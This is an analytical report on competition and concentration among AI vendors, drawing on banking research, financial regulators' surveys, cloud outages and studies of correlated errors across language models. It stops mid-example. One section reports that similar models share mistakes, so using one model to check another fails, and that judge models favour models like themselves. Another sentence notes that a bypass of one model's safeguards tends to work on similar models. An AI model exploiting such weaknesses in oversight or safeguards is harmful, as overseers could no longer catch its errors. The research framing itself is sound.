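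The result also depends on how competition is measured. When Jiang and colleagues used concentration, or simply whether a state had begun to admit out-of-state banks, they found no significant effect for the same banks. In the published version, Jiang, Levine and Lin (2023) again find that competition raised risk. But a bank's share price can be volatile without the bank failing, and investors may have been reacting partly to uncertainty about which banks would win.

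Other research on the opening of these markets found benefits. Jiang, Levine and Lin (2016), in *Competition and Bank Opacity*, used the same method and found that banks facing more competition manipulated their accounts less and had to correct them less often. Berger, Öztekin and Roman (2017) found that competition led banks to aim for more capital and to reach their targets faster. Competition thus seems to have made banks riskier, but also more honest about their condition and keener to hold capital. An earlier study by Jayaratne and Strahan found fewer bad loans after deregulation, although it could not compare banks within a state as Jiang and colleagues did.

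### Towns just above 6,000 people

Deregulation let banks compete more, but it also let them spread across regions and buy one another, and any of these changes could affect their risk. Carlson, Correia and Luck (2018) avoided much of this problem in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* by studying the late nineteenth century, when a national bank could have only one office.

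The founders of such a bank had to put in at least $50,000 in a town of up to 6,000 people, and $100,000 in a larger town. A town's requirement could change only after a census, taken every ten years, and existing banks did not have to raise more money when it rose. If those banks then behaved differently, the likely reason was that new rivals would find it harder to enter.

Charlotte, North Carolina, had 4,473 people in the 1870 census and 7,094 in the 1880 census, so it counts as a town with low barriers to entry in the 1870s and as one that had crossed the 6,000-resident line in the 1880s. Carlson and colleagues followed around 1,700 towns, of which 285 crossed the line. They concentrated on towns close to it, where a few hundred residents determined which side a town was on. Nearly all the towns had only one or two national banks.

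Over the following decade, towns that crossed the line gained 0.25 to 0.3 fewer new national banks on average. Their existing banks increased lending by 13 to 15 percentage points less, a large difference given average growth of about 27 per cent. These banks also held more equity relative to their loans, and their failure rate was about 5 percentage points lower.

Since only 4 per cent of all the banks failed, a gap of 5 points is large, but its exact size is uncertain and less reliable than its direction. Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comment on “The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability”*, give the gap in the final paper as about 8 points. They reproduced the paper's results apart from a small discrepancy caused by a coding error. Most findings survived their further checks, but several lost statistical significance when they removed extreme values,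 and some changed when they used a different set of towns or added a control.

Banks responded to the threat of competition as well as to actual rivals. Lending slowed soon after the census, too early for a lack of new banks to have caused it, and the gap in lending also appeared in towns where the number of banks stayed the same. When entry was easy, existing banks apparently lent freely to leave less business for newcomers.

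This experiment is evidence against the idea that the first few rivals make banks safer. These towns were at the stage where a monopoly might become a duopoly, and easier entry made bank failures more likely. But easier entry also brought more credit, and areas that had it produced more farm output per person. A policy that prevented every bank failure might have cost those towns more than it saved.

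Evidence from a later period suggests the opposite. Carlson and Mitchener, in *Branch Banking, Bank Competition, and Financial Stability*, studied the 1920s and 1930s, when some states let banks open branches. Competition from banks with branches forced weak banks out, and the existing banks that remained became more efficient and more likely to survive a shock. These new competitors were large banks operating in several places, whereas the entrants in the earlier towns were small banks with a single office. The type of bank that enters may therefore matter as much as the number of entrants.

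### Where AI vendors differ from banks

Easier entry made the banks in the 6,000-person towns riskier even though they had no deposit insurance and no central bank to rescue them. Their shareholders could also lose personal property, up to the book value of their shares, on top of their investment. The comparison with AI vendors therefore doesn't depend on deposit insurance, which AI vendors also lack. Like those banks, AI vendors can leave part of the damage to others, including patients and the public.

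Banks also differ from AI vendors in their leverage and their exposure to runs. The example bank has only $9 of its owners' money behind every $100 of assets, so a modest loss can close it. Panic among depositors can also close a bank, because each depositor who leaves takes cash that the others might need. *Bank Failures* (2026), a review of the research, describes how one Indian bank's failure led to withdrawals from other banks that had dealings with it. A hospital that leaves an AI vendor does not make the product worse for the hospitals that stay. The vendor may still run out of money if its investors lose confidence, but failures spread less easily this way than through bank runs.

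Banks must also follow capital rules, and supervisors can close them. The banks that Berger and colleagues found holding extra capital were used to managing a required cushion. AI vendors have no comparable obligation to hold money against the harm their products may do, so there is little reason to expect them to offset risk in the same way.

The standard measures of competition are unreliable for firms that spend heavily for years before they earn a profit. Suppose a vendor charges $8 for a million tokens that cost it $4 to produce. Its Lerner index is 0.5, higher than the average of 0.31 for banks in the Middle East and North Africa in 2011. Yet it may be competing hard for every customer and losing money, because its revenue must also cover training the next model, which marginal cost excludes. An AI vendor's franchise value is also mostly a guess about distant profits, so a rival's launch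 could destroy much of it or hardly change it.

Bank studies provide little evidence about races, in which competitors seek a lead that will last for years. The founders of a second bank in Charlotte hoped only for a share of the town's business. The evidence is therefore more relevant to application vendors selling to hospitals than to frontier developers trying to be first.

Another difficulty is that Carlson and colleagues could follow banks for ten years to see which failed, while an AI vendor would have replaced its models many times in that period.

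The largest gap is in the measurement of harm. Economists can count bank failures over 160 years. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) report that 19 per cent of American national banks that existed between 1863 and 1934 failed, as did 13 per cent of commercial banks between 1935 and 2023. *Bank Failures* notes that supervisors usually decide when a modern bank fails, so even this count now depends partly on judgement. There is no agreed count of AI harms, and no common scale for adding up a missed tumour, a leaked database and an agent that attacks another company.

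A bank's failure also harms its customers directly, but an AI vendor can prosper while its product hurts people, or go bankrupt without having hurt anyone. Research on banks is therefore a better guide to whether AI vendors will survive than to whether their products are safe.

### What carries over

The distinction between concentration and competition also applies to AI, because it does not depend on deposits or leverage. Someone who only counted banks would have missed the change in lending in towns where the number of banks stayed the same. For AI, it would help to know how easily a new vendor can start selling to hospitals and how often hospitals switch vendors.

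Measuring different kinds of safety separately also seems wise. Competition led American banks to report their accounts more honestly, but it also made their shares more volatile, and a single score could have hidden both effects. AI vendors under competitive pressure might likewise publish more test results while leaving less time for the tests. Anyone who read only the published results would think safety had improved.

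The banking evidence does not support a general rule that competition is either dangerous or harmless. The two natural experiments are better evidence of cause than the average of 66 studies, and they give reason to worry about what happens when rivals reduce a vendor's future profits. But both come from the same country and measure the risk to banks under particular rules. They do not justify protecting a dominant AI vendor, especially since the towns with protected banks also had less credit and weaker economies.

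The method may be more useful than the results. If a government made it more expensive to start selling medical AI in one region but exempted vendors already there, researchers could compare how existing vendors behaved on either side of the border. Frontier developers sell worldwide, so the method would suit only smaller companies that sell tools to local hospitals. It would also require the hospitals to have recorded errors in the same way before the rule changed.

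## What do financial regulators find about reliance on a few cloud and AI suppliers?

Finance has the best public data on which firms depend on which technology suppliers, because supervisors can ask banks for it. Banks need supervisors' permission to operate, and supervisors already check how banks manage the outside companies behind their important services. Researchers studying other industries mostly have to rely on what companies choose to publish, as Cen and colleagues did when they mapped the AI supply network.

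The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, gives the widest view of what supervisors know in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The report draws on a survey of FSB members, which produced 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most of them collect data on how financial firms use AI, but they find it harder to track specific risks. Among these risks, they have made the most progress on tracking dependence on outside suppliers, often because they could build on existing rules.

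### Which suppliers could endanger the system

The FSB first considers whether a supplier's service is critical to a bank, meaning that losing it could threaten the bank's survival, its essential operations or its ability to meet its main legal duties. It then looks at concentration, how easily the supplier could be replaced, and how quickly it could restore a failed service. A bad result on one of these tests does not necessarily endanger the financial system, but a combination can.

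These four invented suppliers each serve some of a country's 100 banks:

| Supplier | Banks served | What the banks use it for | Time needed to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | drafting emails | one week |
| B | 3 | approving payments | six months |
| C | 60 | approving payments | one hour |
| D | 60 | approving payments | six months |

Supplier A has the most customers, but its failure would only be a nuisance. B's failure could ruin three banks, though the financial system could probably survive that unless the banks were very large. If C failed, most payments would stop for an hour. D's failure would be the most worrying, unless D could restore its own service within the hour.

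Criticality is the hardest of these to judge, because it depends on how each firm works and it changes over time. A bank might buy a tool that summarises loan applications as a convenience for its analysts. Two years later, it might have half as many analysts and be unable to process applications without the tool, even though its contract with the supplier hasn't changed. The FSB notes that surveys alone may not reveal this dependence.

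### How banks come to depend on AI suppliers

In a case study of generative AI, the FSB divides the supply chain into chips, cloud computing, training data, models and applications. It considers chips the most concentrated layer. Training data can become concentrated because a company with many users collects more data, improves its service and attracts more users. The FSB says many financial firms must either use outside companies' models or go without generative AI.

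Several large technology companies now sell services at more than one layer. A bank that takes its computing, storage and model from the same company may get faster, cheaper service, but has to replace all three if it leaves. Some suppliers also set prices or conditions that discourage customers from combining their services with a rival's. AI agents can increase reliance further, because a bank connects them to many of its other tools.

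Open-weight models reduce this dependence, and small ones are particularly easy for a bank to run itself because they need far less computing power. But a bank may download a model or a software library without signing a contract, so a supervisor who asked only for a list of contracts would miss it. The bank would also have little recourse if the software had a serious fault.

### What supervisors do not measure

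The FSB proposes that supervisors collect figures such as the share of AI applications that come from outside suppliers, the number of critical services that rely on one supplier or a closely connected group, and the number of very large banks that use outside AI for critical operations. It also suggests counting the firms that use each popular model and recording serious incidents at AI suppliers.

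The FSB suggests measuring substitutability by comparing the price and performance of widely used models, for example on public leaderboards. This shows whether a comparable model exists, but not how long a bank would need to adopt it. Even if two models have equal scores, a bank might need four months to test the second one on its own documents, connect it to its systems and get approval from its risk managers.

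The FSB found little evidence that authorities were examining in depth how easily customers could replace one AI service with another. This is a serious gap, because the argument that competition improves resilience depends on whether customers can switch.

Fewer than half of the authorities collected the data every year, and none did so more often, while a frontier developer may replace its best model several times a year. Most of the data collections were voluntary, so firms with something to hide may have declined to take part. Authorities generally don't survey the AI suppliers themselves, many of which are outside their jurisdiction.

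The FSB also found that firms differ in what they count as third-party AI. If two banks adapt the same outside model to detect fraud, one might report it as a third-party system and the other as one it developed itself. A low figure for third-party AI may therefore partly reflect how firms classify their systems.

Results from smaller surveys are consistent with heavy reliance. The FSB cites the Swiss regulator's finding that, among respondents that used AI, over 90 per cent used chatbots from AI companies. The regulator also found that many smaller institutions relied entirely on outside suppliers for their AI. Some Japanese firms told their regulator that they used open-source software to avoid depending on particular suppliers.

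### The British survey

The most detailed figures come from Britain, where two regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), survey financial firms about AI every two years. They published the latest results in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) on October 26. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that the survey reached 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and that 105 completed the full version. The previous round, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), had 118 respondents, according to Tech Monitor.

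The survey asks firms to list their AI systems, rate how material (important) each one is, and say whether a third party implemented it. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, compares the two rounds:

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that third parties implemented | 33% | 39% |
| AI systems that firms rated highly material | 16% | 7% |
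| Highly material systems that third parties implemented | 35% | 53% |

The figure of 53 per cent is the third-party share of highly material AI systems, not of all AI systems in financial firms. Of every 1,000 systems in the 2026 survey, about 70 were highly material, and third parties had implemented 37 of those. In 2024, about 160 were highly material and third parties had implemented 56 of them, so highly material third-party systems have become a smaller share of all AI systems.

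The survey suggests that firms now get more of their important AI from outside. In 2024, 17 per cent of third-party systems were highly material, compared with 16 per cent of in-house ones. By 2026 the figures were roughly 10 and 5 per cent. Wraight also reports that the total number of highly material systems rose over those two years. Since the third-party share of that total went from 35 to 53 per cent, the number of highly material third-party systems must have grown by at least half.

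Some of that growth may come from the sample, which had two-thirds more firms in 2026, and the regulators warn against comparing the rounds too directly. The ten firms that reported the most systems accounted for 43 per cent of the total, while almost half of firms reported ten or fewer. If two or three of the top ten had changed how they count systems, the percentages for the whole survey could have shifted. Comparing only the firms that answered both times would give a better idea of the trend.

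The three largest cloud and computing suppliers accounted for 79 per cent of the relationships that firms reported, up from about three-quarters in 2024. The FSB notes that the top three model suppliers made up 44 per cent of those named in 2024, up from 18 per cent in 2022. These figures count relationships without weighting them by importance, so a bank that runs its payments on Amazon's cloud counts the same as one that stores old emails there.

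AI agents do not yet seem critical to most of these firms. Among the 105 that completed the full survey, 80 per cent had deployed agents, but only 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9 per cent used agents, or planned to in the coming year, for sensitive work such as executing trades or initiating payments. Losing an agent would therefore mostly slow staff down, though other kinds of AI, such as fraud detectors, may already be harder to do without.

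The survey also casts doubt on the suggestion in earlier sections that corporate buyers can reward a careful vendor because they employ specialists who test what they buy. Only 24 per cent of respondents reported deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77 per cent for systems they had built, and 81 per cent relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. If banks, which have strict rules and large technology departments, know so little about the AI they buy, vendors probably face only weak pressure to compete on aspects of safety that buyers cannot easily see.

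Forty per cent of respondents rated dependence on critical third parties as a high or severe concern now, and 63 per cent expected it to be that serious within one to three years. More of them, 57 per cent, already rated AI-related cyberattacks as a high or severe concern.

### Different tasks, one supplier

Banks and asset managers increasingly use AI to score borrowers, detect fraud and manage investments. A supervisor who examines one use at a time can miss a supplier that many firms share. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (Weistroffer, 2026), written for the European Central Bank (ECB), discusses such shared risks. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the ECB research found that the same technology could expose firms to common risks even when they used it for different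 tasks.

For example, suppose 30 per cent of banks use one developer's model for credit scoring, 30 per cent use it for fraud detection and 30 per cent use it for customer service. In each of these markets, the developer looks like one supplier among several. If banks choose a supplier for each task independently, 34 per cent of banks avoid the developer in all three tasks (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The other 66 per cent depend on it for at least one task, so one fault could disrupt about two-thirds of banks at once. About 22 per cent would lose at least two of the three functions. A bank that buys these functions from different application vendors may not know that it depends on the developer, because the contracts do not have to mention it.

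A lender also faces risks through its borrowers. According to the ECB research, financial firms lend to and invest in companies that AI is changing. Even a bank that used no AI might therefore suffer if a supplier's failure left many of the bank's borrowers unable to do business, although a short outage would rarely stop them from repaying a loan.

The research appeared on November 18 in the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026). The review's foreword lists heavy reliance on a few outside suppliers among the operational risks from AI, and notes that AI companies are taking on more debt. A supplier could therefore stop operating for financial reasons even though its technology still worked, and banks would have to replace it while markets were under strain.

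The ECB research recommends better data and stronger oversight of critical suppliers. The surveys it uses have different definitions and cover different populations, which shows why better data are needed. The research explains convincingly how firms could share a risk, but it does not estimate how often a shared failure would happen or how much it would cost.

### Who oversees the suppliers

Financial regulators traditionally supervised banks and left the banks to supervise their suppliers. This works poorly with a supplier like Amazon, because one bank has little bargaining power over it and cannot find out how many other banks use the same data centre. Regulators can add up all the banks' exposures, and new laws let them deal directly with the suppliers.

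Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. European supervisors use these registers to decide which suppliers are critical, and can then inspect those suppliers and recommend changes. The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

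Britain has a similar system for what it calls critical third parties. The regulators' rules took effect on January 1, 2025, but they apply to a supplier only after the Treasury designates it. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that Meg Hillier, who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, complained in April 2026 that the powers were "sitting unused". The Treasury has since designated the British or European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Oversight was due to begin on July 13, 2026.

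Designated suppliers in Britain must report serious incidents to regulators and test how they would cope with severe disruption. Banks must still investigate their suppliers and plan for failures themselves. Designation does not certify a supplier's quality, and the oversight covers resilience, not product safety.

The British list covers cloud suppliers better than AI model suppliers. It includes Google and Microsoft, which also sell AI models, but no company whose main business is developing them. If a bank uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud, the regulators oversee Amazon but not Anthropic. According to the Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the AI Consortium, a group of public and private members, is studying concentration among model suppliers. Its work could provide a basis for designating one later.

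Pape (2026), in *New York tells banks to find their single points of failure*, reports on guidance from September in which the state's regulator asked firms to identify where several critical functions rely on one supplier. The regulator had not asked for this in its earlier guidance on vendors. In the example with one developer and three tasks, the new guidance would apply to the 22 per cent of banks that could lose two or more functions together. No bank can see the others' contracts, so a regulator would have to combine the banks' answers to find that two-thirds of all banks had the developer in common.

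### Is a large supplier more dangerous?

Regulators' figures show that many firms rely on a few suppliers, but that doesn't mean more suppliers would make firms safer. A large supplier can afford spare data centres and round-the-clock security staff, and may be much more reliable than the equipment it replaces. The FSB acknowledges that well-resourced suppliers can improve financial firms' resilience.

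Whether that outweighs the danger of a shared failure depends on how much worse it is for many banks to go down at the same time. Suppose 100 banks run their own servers, and each has 20 hours of outages a year at random times. If they all move to one cloud provider that is down for 4 hours a year, their combined outages fall from 2,000 hours to 400, which is a great improvement if every lost hour does equal harm.

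But customers of a failed bank can often pay with a card from another bank, unless every bank is down. We can represent this by assuming that the harm per hour grows with the square of the number of banks affected, so ten banks stopping together do 100 times as much harm per hour as one. The table compares four arrangements, assuming that separate suppliers fail independently.

| Arrangement | Outages per supplier per year | Bank-hours lost | Harm |
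|---|---|---|---|
| Each bank runs its own servers | 20 hours | 2,000 | about 2,450 |
| One cloud provider | 4 hours | 400 | 40,000 |
| Four equally reliable cloud providers | 4 hours | 400 | about 10,000 |
| Four less reliable cloud providers | 16 hours | 1,600 | about 40,000 |

On this measure, the single cloud provider causes 16 times as much harm as the banks' own servers, despite being five times as reliable. It would have to be down for less than 15 minutes a year to cause less harm than the servers. Dividing the banks among four providers cuts the harm by three-quarters if the new providers are as reliable as the old one, but doesn't reduce it at all if they fail four times as often.

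The squared harm is an assumption, and nobody knows the right figure for banks. It probably overstates the harm for a tool that drafts emails and may understate it for payments. This is another reason to judge how critical a service is before breaking up a supplier or urging banks to leave it.

Regulators also have much more evidence of exposure than of losses. The British survey recorded the number of systems and respondents' concerns, and the FSB found that financial firms appeared to make limited use of generative AI for critical operations. The FSB also reports little evidence so far that firms using similar AI have moved markets together. It cites Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), who found that ChatGPT outages coincided with changes in trading volume and in the gap between buying and selling prices. These changes suggest that investors noticed the outages, but they are much less serious than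 a bank failure.

A lack of recorded losses doesn't prove the technology is safe, especially when firms have only recently started using it for important work. If supervisors collected several years of incident reports, recording how long each supplier was down and how many firms each outage affected, they could check whether large suppliers are more reliable, and by how much.

Until then, some of the most prominent arguments for supplier choice come from groups with a commercial interest in it. *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that techUK, a trade association for technology companies, published a paper on November 25 on how more competition in AI and cloud services could help British finance grow. The paper also argued that financial firms need control and choice but don't have to own their technology. Smaller suppliers would gain customers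 if banks spread their contracts more widely, and foreign suppliers would benefit if Britain did not insist on domestic ownership. The paper may still be right, but its argument about growth doesn't show whether more competition would reduce outages.

More suppliers can make a bank less resilient. The FSB warns that a firm with too many may find its systems too complex to manage. Suppose a bank's loan process needs three suppliers, one to read documents, another to score the borrower and a third to check for fraud. If each is down 0.1 per cent of the time, or about 9 hours a year, the process stops for about 26 hours a year. If the bank instead buys one service that does all three jobs and keeps a second supplier ready to take over immediately, both would be down together for only about 32 seconds a year, provided they fail independently.

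## Do several AI vendors fail separately or together?

AI vendors compete for customers but share data centres, network services and much of their training data, so some of their failures will coincide.

### Spreading customers and switching vendors

Dividing a country's hospitals among four vendors instead of one makes outages smaller but more frequent. If each vendor is down on 1 per cent of days, independently of the others, all four will be down together on one day in 100 million. But the chance that at least one is down on any given day is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9 per cent. The country would therefore have about fourteen days of partial outage a year instead of about four days of total outage.

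That helps the health system, but a hospital that cannot switch still loses its AI on 1 per cent of days. To reduce its own outages, it needs a second vendor it can switch to. If that vendor fails independently of the first and can take over immediately, the hospital would be without AI for about 53 minutes a year instead of three and a half days.

The other vendors also need enough capacity to serve the failed vendor's customers. If one of four equal vendors fails and its customers split evenly among the other three, each has to take on a third more work. Vendors don't like to leave expensive chips idle, so they may not have that much spare capacity, and a rush of new customers could slow the service for everyone.

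### When one fault stops every vendor

Now keep each vendor's failure rate at 1 per cent of days, but suppose that a tenth of those failures come from a fault that stops all the vendors at once. The shared fault happens on 0.1 per cent of days, and each vendor has separate trouble on another 0.9 per cent. The chance that n vendors are all down is then about

0.001 + 0.009ⁿ.

Two vendors are down together on 0.108 per cent of days and three on 0.100 per cent. Over a year, a deployer would have no working vendor for these lengths of time:

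| Vendors it can use | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 hours | 88 hours |
| 2 | 53 minutes | 9.5 hours |
| 3 | 32 seconds | 8.8 hours |
| 4 | under a second | 8.8 hours |

Even with the shared fault, adding a second vendor removes almost 90% of the lost time. A third saves another 42 minutes a year, and a fourth saves only seconds. Keeping two vendors but halving the shared part of their failures saves more than four hours. A deployer therefore reduces downtime much more by choosing a second vendor on a different cloud than by adding a third on the same one.

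The one-tenth figure is an assumption, and the true share probably varies between pairs of vendors. Recent outages give some idea of where shared faults come from.

### Shared clouds and gateways

Late on October 19, 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) lost contact with DynamoDB, a database service, in its Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to the software that maintains the database's entry in DNS, the internet's address book. AWS ran three independent copies of this software so that one could fail safely, but this arrangement made the fault possible. One copy, running late, put an old list of addresses into use just as another was deleting old lists. That left the entry empty, and engineers had to repair it by hand.

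The database recovered in just under three hours, but other AWS services that depended on it then had to recover too, so the disruption lasted fourteen and a half hours. Michigan Public's *Outage at Amazon Web Services disrupts websites across the internet* (2025) lists the companies behind two competing chatbots, ChatGPT and Perplexity, among those that reported problems.

Some AWS customers kept working without a second supplier because they could use copies of their database in other regions, though recent changes were slow to reach those copies. But the regions were not completely separate. For about an hour and a half, some customers in every region could not log in to AWS's data warehouse, because it checked their credentials in Virginia. AWS's support centre moved to another region as planned, but then locked out customers because a different system gave it faulty account data.

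A month later, a fault at Cloudflare had a similar effect. Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks, and about a fifth of the world's websites use it. According to Cloudflare (2025), a database change on November 18 doubled the size of a file that helps its network recognise bots. The network automatically copied the file to all its machines, where it was too big for the software that reads it.

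In the Cloudflare outage, most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and everything was working after just under six. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) notes that Claude's problems were reported but not confirmed. If both chatbots failed, a company that kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both.

Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software at the time, and the bad file affected both. The new version returned errors. The old one kept running but rated every visitor as a bot, so websites that blocked bots turned away real people. Two AI products that are built differently can likewise fail together if both rely on the same outside service.

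Some of Cloudflare's customers moved their websites off Cloudflare during the outage. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that others could not, because they were unable to reach the Cloudflare control panel they needed to make the switch, or because Cloudflare also managed their DNS entries. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the panel's login page used Cloudflare's own bot test, which had also failed. Only customers who were already logged in, or who had set up another means of access, could make changes.

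If an AI deployer sends all its requests through one gateway that chooses between vendors, it loses access to all of them when the gateway fails.

On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare made another change that took effect instantly, and it stopped traffic for 28 per cent of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare then decided to release such changes gradually, as it already did with new software, so that a bad one would reach only a few machines before it was stopped. If that works, AI vendors behind Cloudflare will be less likely to fail together, without any customer having to add a supplier.

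### The AI outages of 2026

On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had trouble on the same morning. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but it is unusual for all three services to fail at once.

Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that the vendors gave different causes for their outages. OpenAI blamed a routing error that began at 14:43 UTC. It fixed the error 34 minutes later but then had another spell of errors. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, and its effects ended by 16:16. SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that makes Grok, had an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours, and the company apologised to the "compute partners" affected.

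Anthropic is one such partner. Since May it has had access to Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, under a deal described in SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, reports that the data centre is in Memphis and that the rent is $1.25 billion a month. A failure there may have brought down both Claude and Grok, but neither company has confirmed this, and Xinhua found no public confirmation that any of the outages had a common cause.

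Chance alone could explain some of the overlap. If each of the three services has trouble 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three will be in trouble together for about half a minute a year. At 3 per cent, the overlap rises to 14 minutes. Minor faults may well be that frequent, and they probably cluster in American working hours, when demand is highest. Unrelated failures sometimes coincide. On the day of the big Cloudflare outage, the company's status page also went down, although it ran entirely on other companies' equipment, which led some of Cloudflare's engineers to suspect an attack.

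Still, the rental deal matters whatever caused the September outage. A bank that uses Claude and keeps Grok as a backup has contracts with two rivals, but part of the computing for both may come from the same company in the same city.

Two outages on November 23, 2026 were clearly separate. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) records errors on Claude from 09:50 to 11:08 UTC, and its *ChatGPT problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) records trouble for ChatGPT users from 15:50 to 16:39. Anyone able to use both could have worked all day. Switching to a different Claude model would have helped less, because the errors affected every current Claude model. Companies that run several models from one vendor are exposed to failures like this one.

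How much downtime a backup prevents depends on how long the switch takes. IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) covers a longer episode that lasted 4 hours and 24 minutes.

| Outage | Length | Time saved by a one-hour switch | Time saved by a five-minute switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 23 | 49 min | none | 44 min |
| Claude, November 23 | 78 min | 18 min | 73 min |
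| ChatGPT, November 25 | 264 min | 204 min | 259 min |

These figures overstate how much the backup would have helped, because only some users had trouble and the site counts an incident as continuing until everything looks normal, though Anthropic had put a fix in place after 18 minutes. A deployer whose staff need an hour to switch would also be tempted to wait for the vendor to recover, which is often sensible when outages are this short. In short outages, a backup vendor is most useful when the switch is automatic.

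### Models that make the same mistakes

An AI service can be running normally and still give a wrong answer. If another vendor's model gives the same wrong answer, switching to it won't help, and neither will using one model to check the other.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public sets of results on multiple-choice questions. The set from Stanford's Helm leaderboard covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the set from the Hugging Face leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. For every pair of models, they took the questions that both had got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

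On Helm, each question has three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would pick the same option a third of the time if they chose at random. On average, they picked the same one 60 per cent of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

Whether models fail separately or together makes a big difference to a hospital that compares two vendors' models and sends disagreements to a doctor. Suppose each model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and each case has three possible wrong answers. If the errors are independent, both models are wrong in 1 per cent of cases and give the same wrong answer in a third of those, so the hospital misses an error in one case in 300. Now suppose that when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that they then give the same wrong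 answer 60 per cent of the time, as on Helm. The hospital now misses an error in one case in 33. The 60 per cent figure comes from Kim and colleagues, but they didn't measure how often both models are wrong on the same case, so "half the time" is an assumption.

Buying models from different companies gives limited protection against shared errors. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of Helm, when two models of average accuracy from different companies both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. For two models from the same company, the figure is only about 2 percentage points higher. It rises to about 74 per cent for models from different companies that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, a shared developer and high accuracy have effects of about the same size. A deployer that picks the two best models on the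 market may therefore get two that make unusually similar mistakes.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues reached the same conclusion about capable models with a measure that also accounts for each model's confidence in each answer. In a preliminary analysis of the cause, they found that training models to follow instructions strengthens the trend. They also found that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. Kim and colleagues likewise found that when they used one model's answers to mark another's, models weaker than the judge got too much credit, because mistakes the two models shared were marked as correct.

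Later research has extended this from general knowledge to particular kinds of work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A vote among fifteen models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so the models did differ in useful ways, but a law firm with all fifteen would have had no way to know which one to believe.

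Programs written by different models also fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Letting five programs vote on each result improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent failures. The paper also describes an experiment in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents write 48 versions of one program, and many of these shared failures too. Their experiment repeated a classic study by Knight and Leveson, in which human programmers working separately still made some of the same mistakes, because some problems have parts that are hard for everyone.

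Shared weaknesses may also help attackers. Someone who gets around one model's safeguards will naturally try the same method on others, and the more alike the models are, the more likely it is to work.

A weakness of these measurements is that researchers must choose what counts as independent. Nathanael Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the amount of excess agreement depends on that choice, and on which models and questions a researcher includes. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts 60 per cent of people who answer wrongly, and the other two attract 20 per cent each. Two people answering independently would then pick the same wrong option on 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2², or 44 per cent, of the questions they both got wrong. The 60 per cent agreement on Helm looks much less remarkable when compared with 44 per cent instead of a third.

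A few of the shared errors may be correct answers. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right answer, and the researchers will record it as a shared mistake.

The baseline hardly matters to a deployer, though, because if two vendors' models give the same tempting wrong answer, one is a poor check on the other, whether the cause is their training or the question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) sensibly recommends testing the models against each other on the failures that matter instead of counting providers.

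### Is it bad if everyone uses the same model?

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm by many organisations to make decisions. The term comes from the farming practice of planting a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan started the formal study of it in 2021. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), their main result is that society can be worse off even when the shared algorithm is better than anything each firm could use alone.

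In a simple example, two firms are recruiting, and one outstanding engineer is among the applicants. A commercial AI tool ranks the engineer first 70 per cent of the time, while each firm's own staff would do so 50 per cent of the time, independently of the other firm. When the tool or the staff don't rank the engineer first, they rank the engineer near the bottom. The firms are equally likely to choose first.

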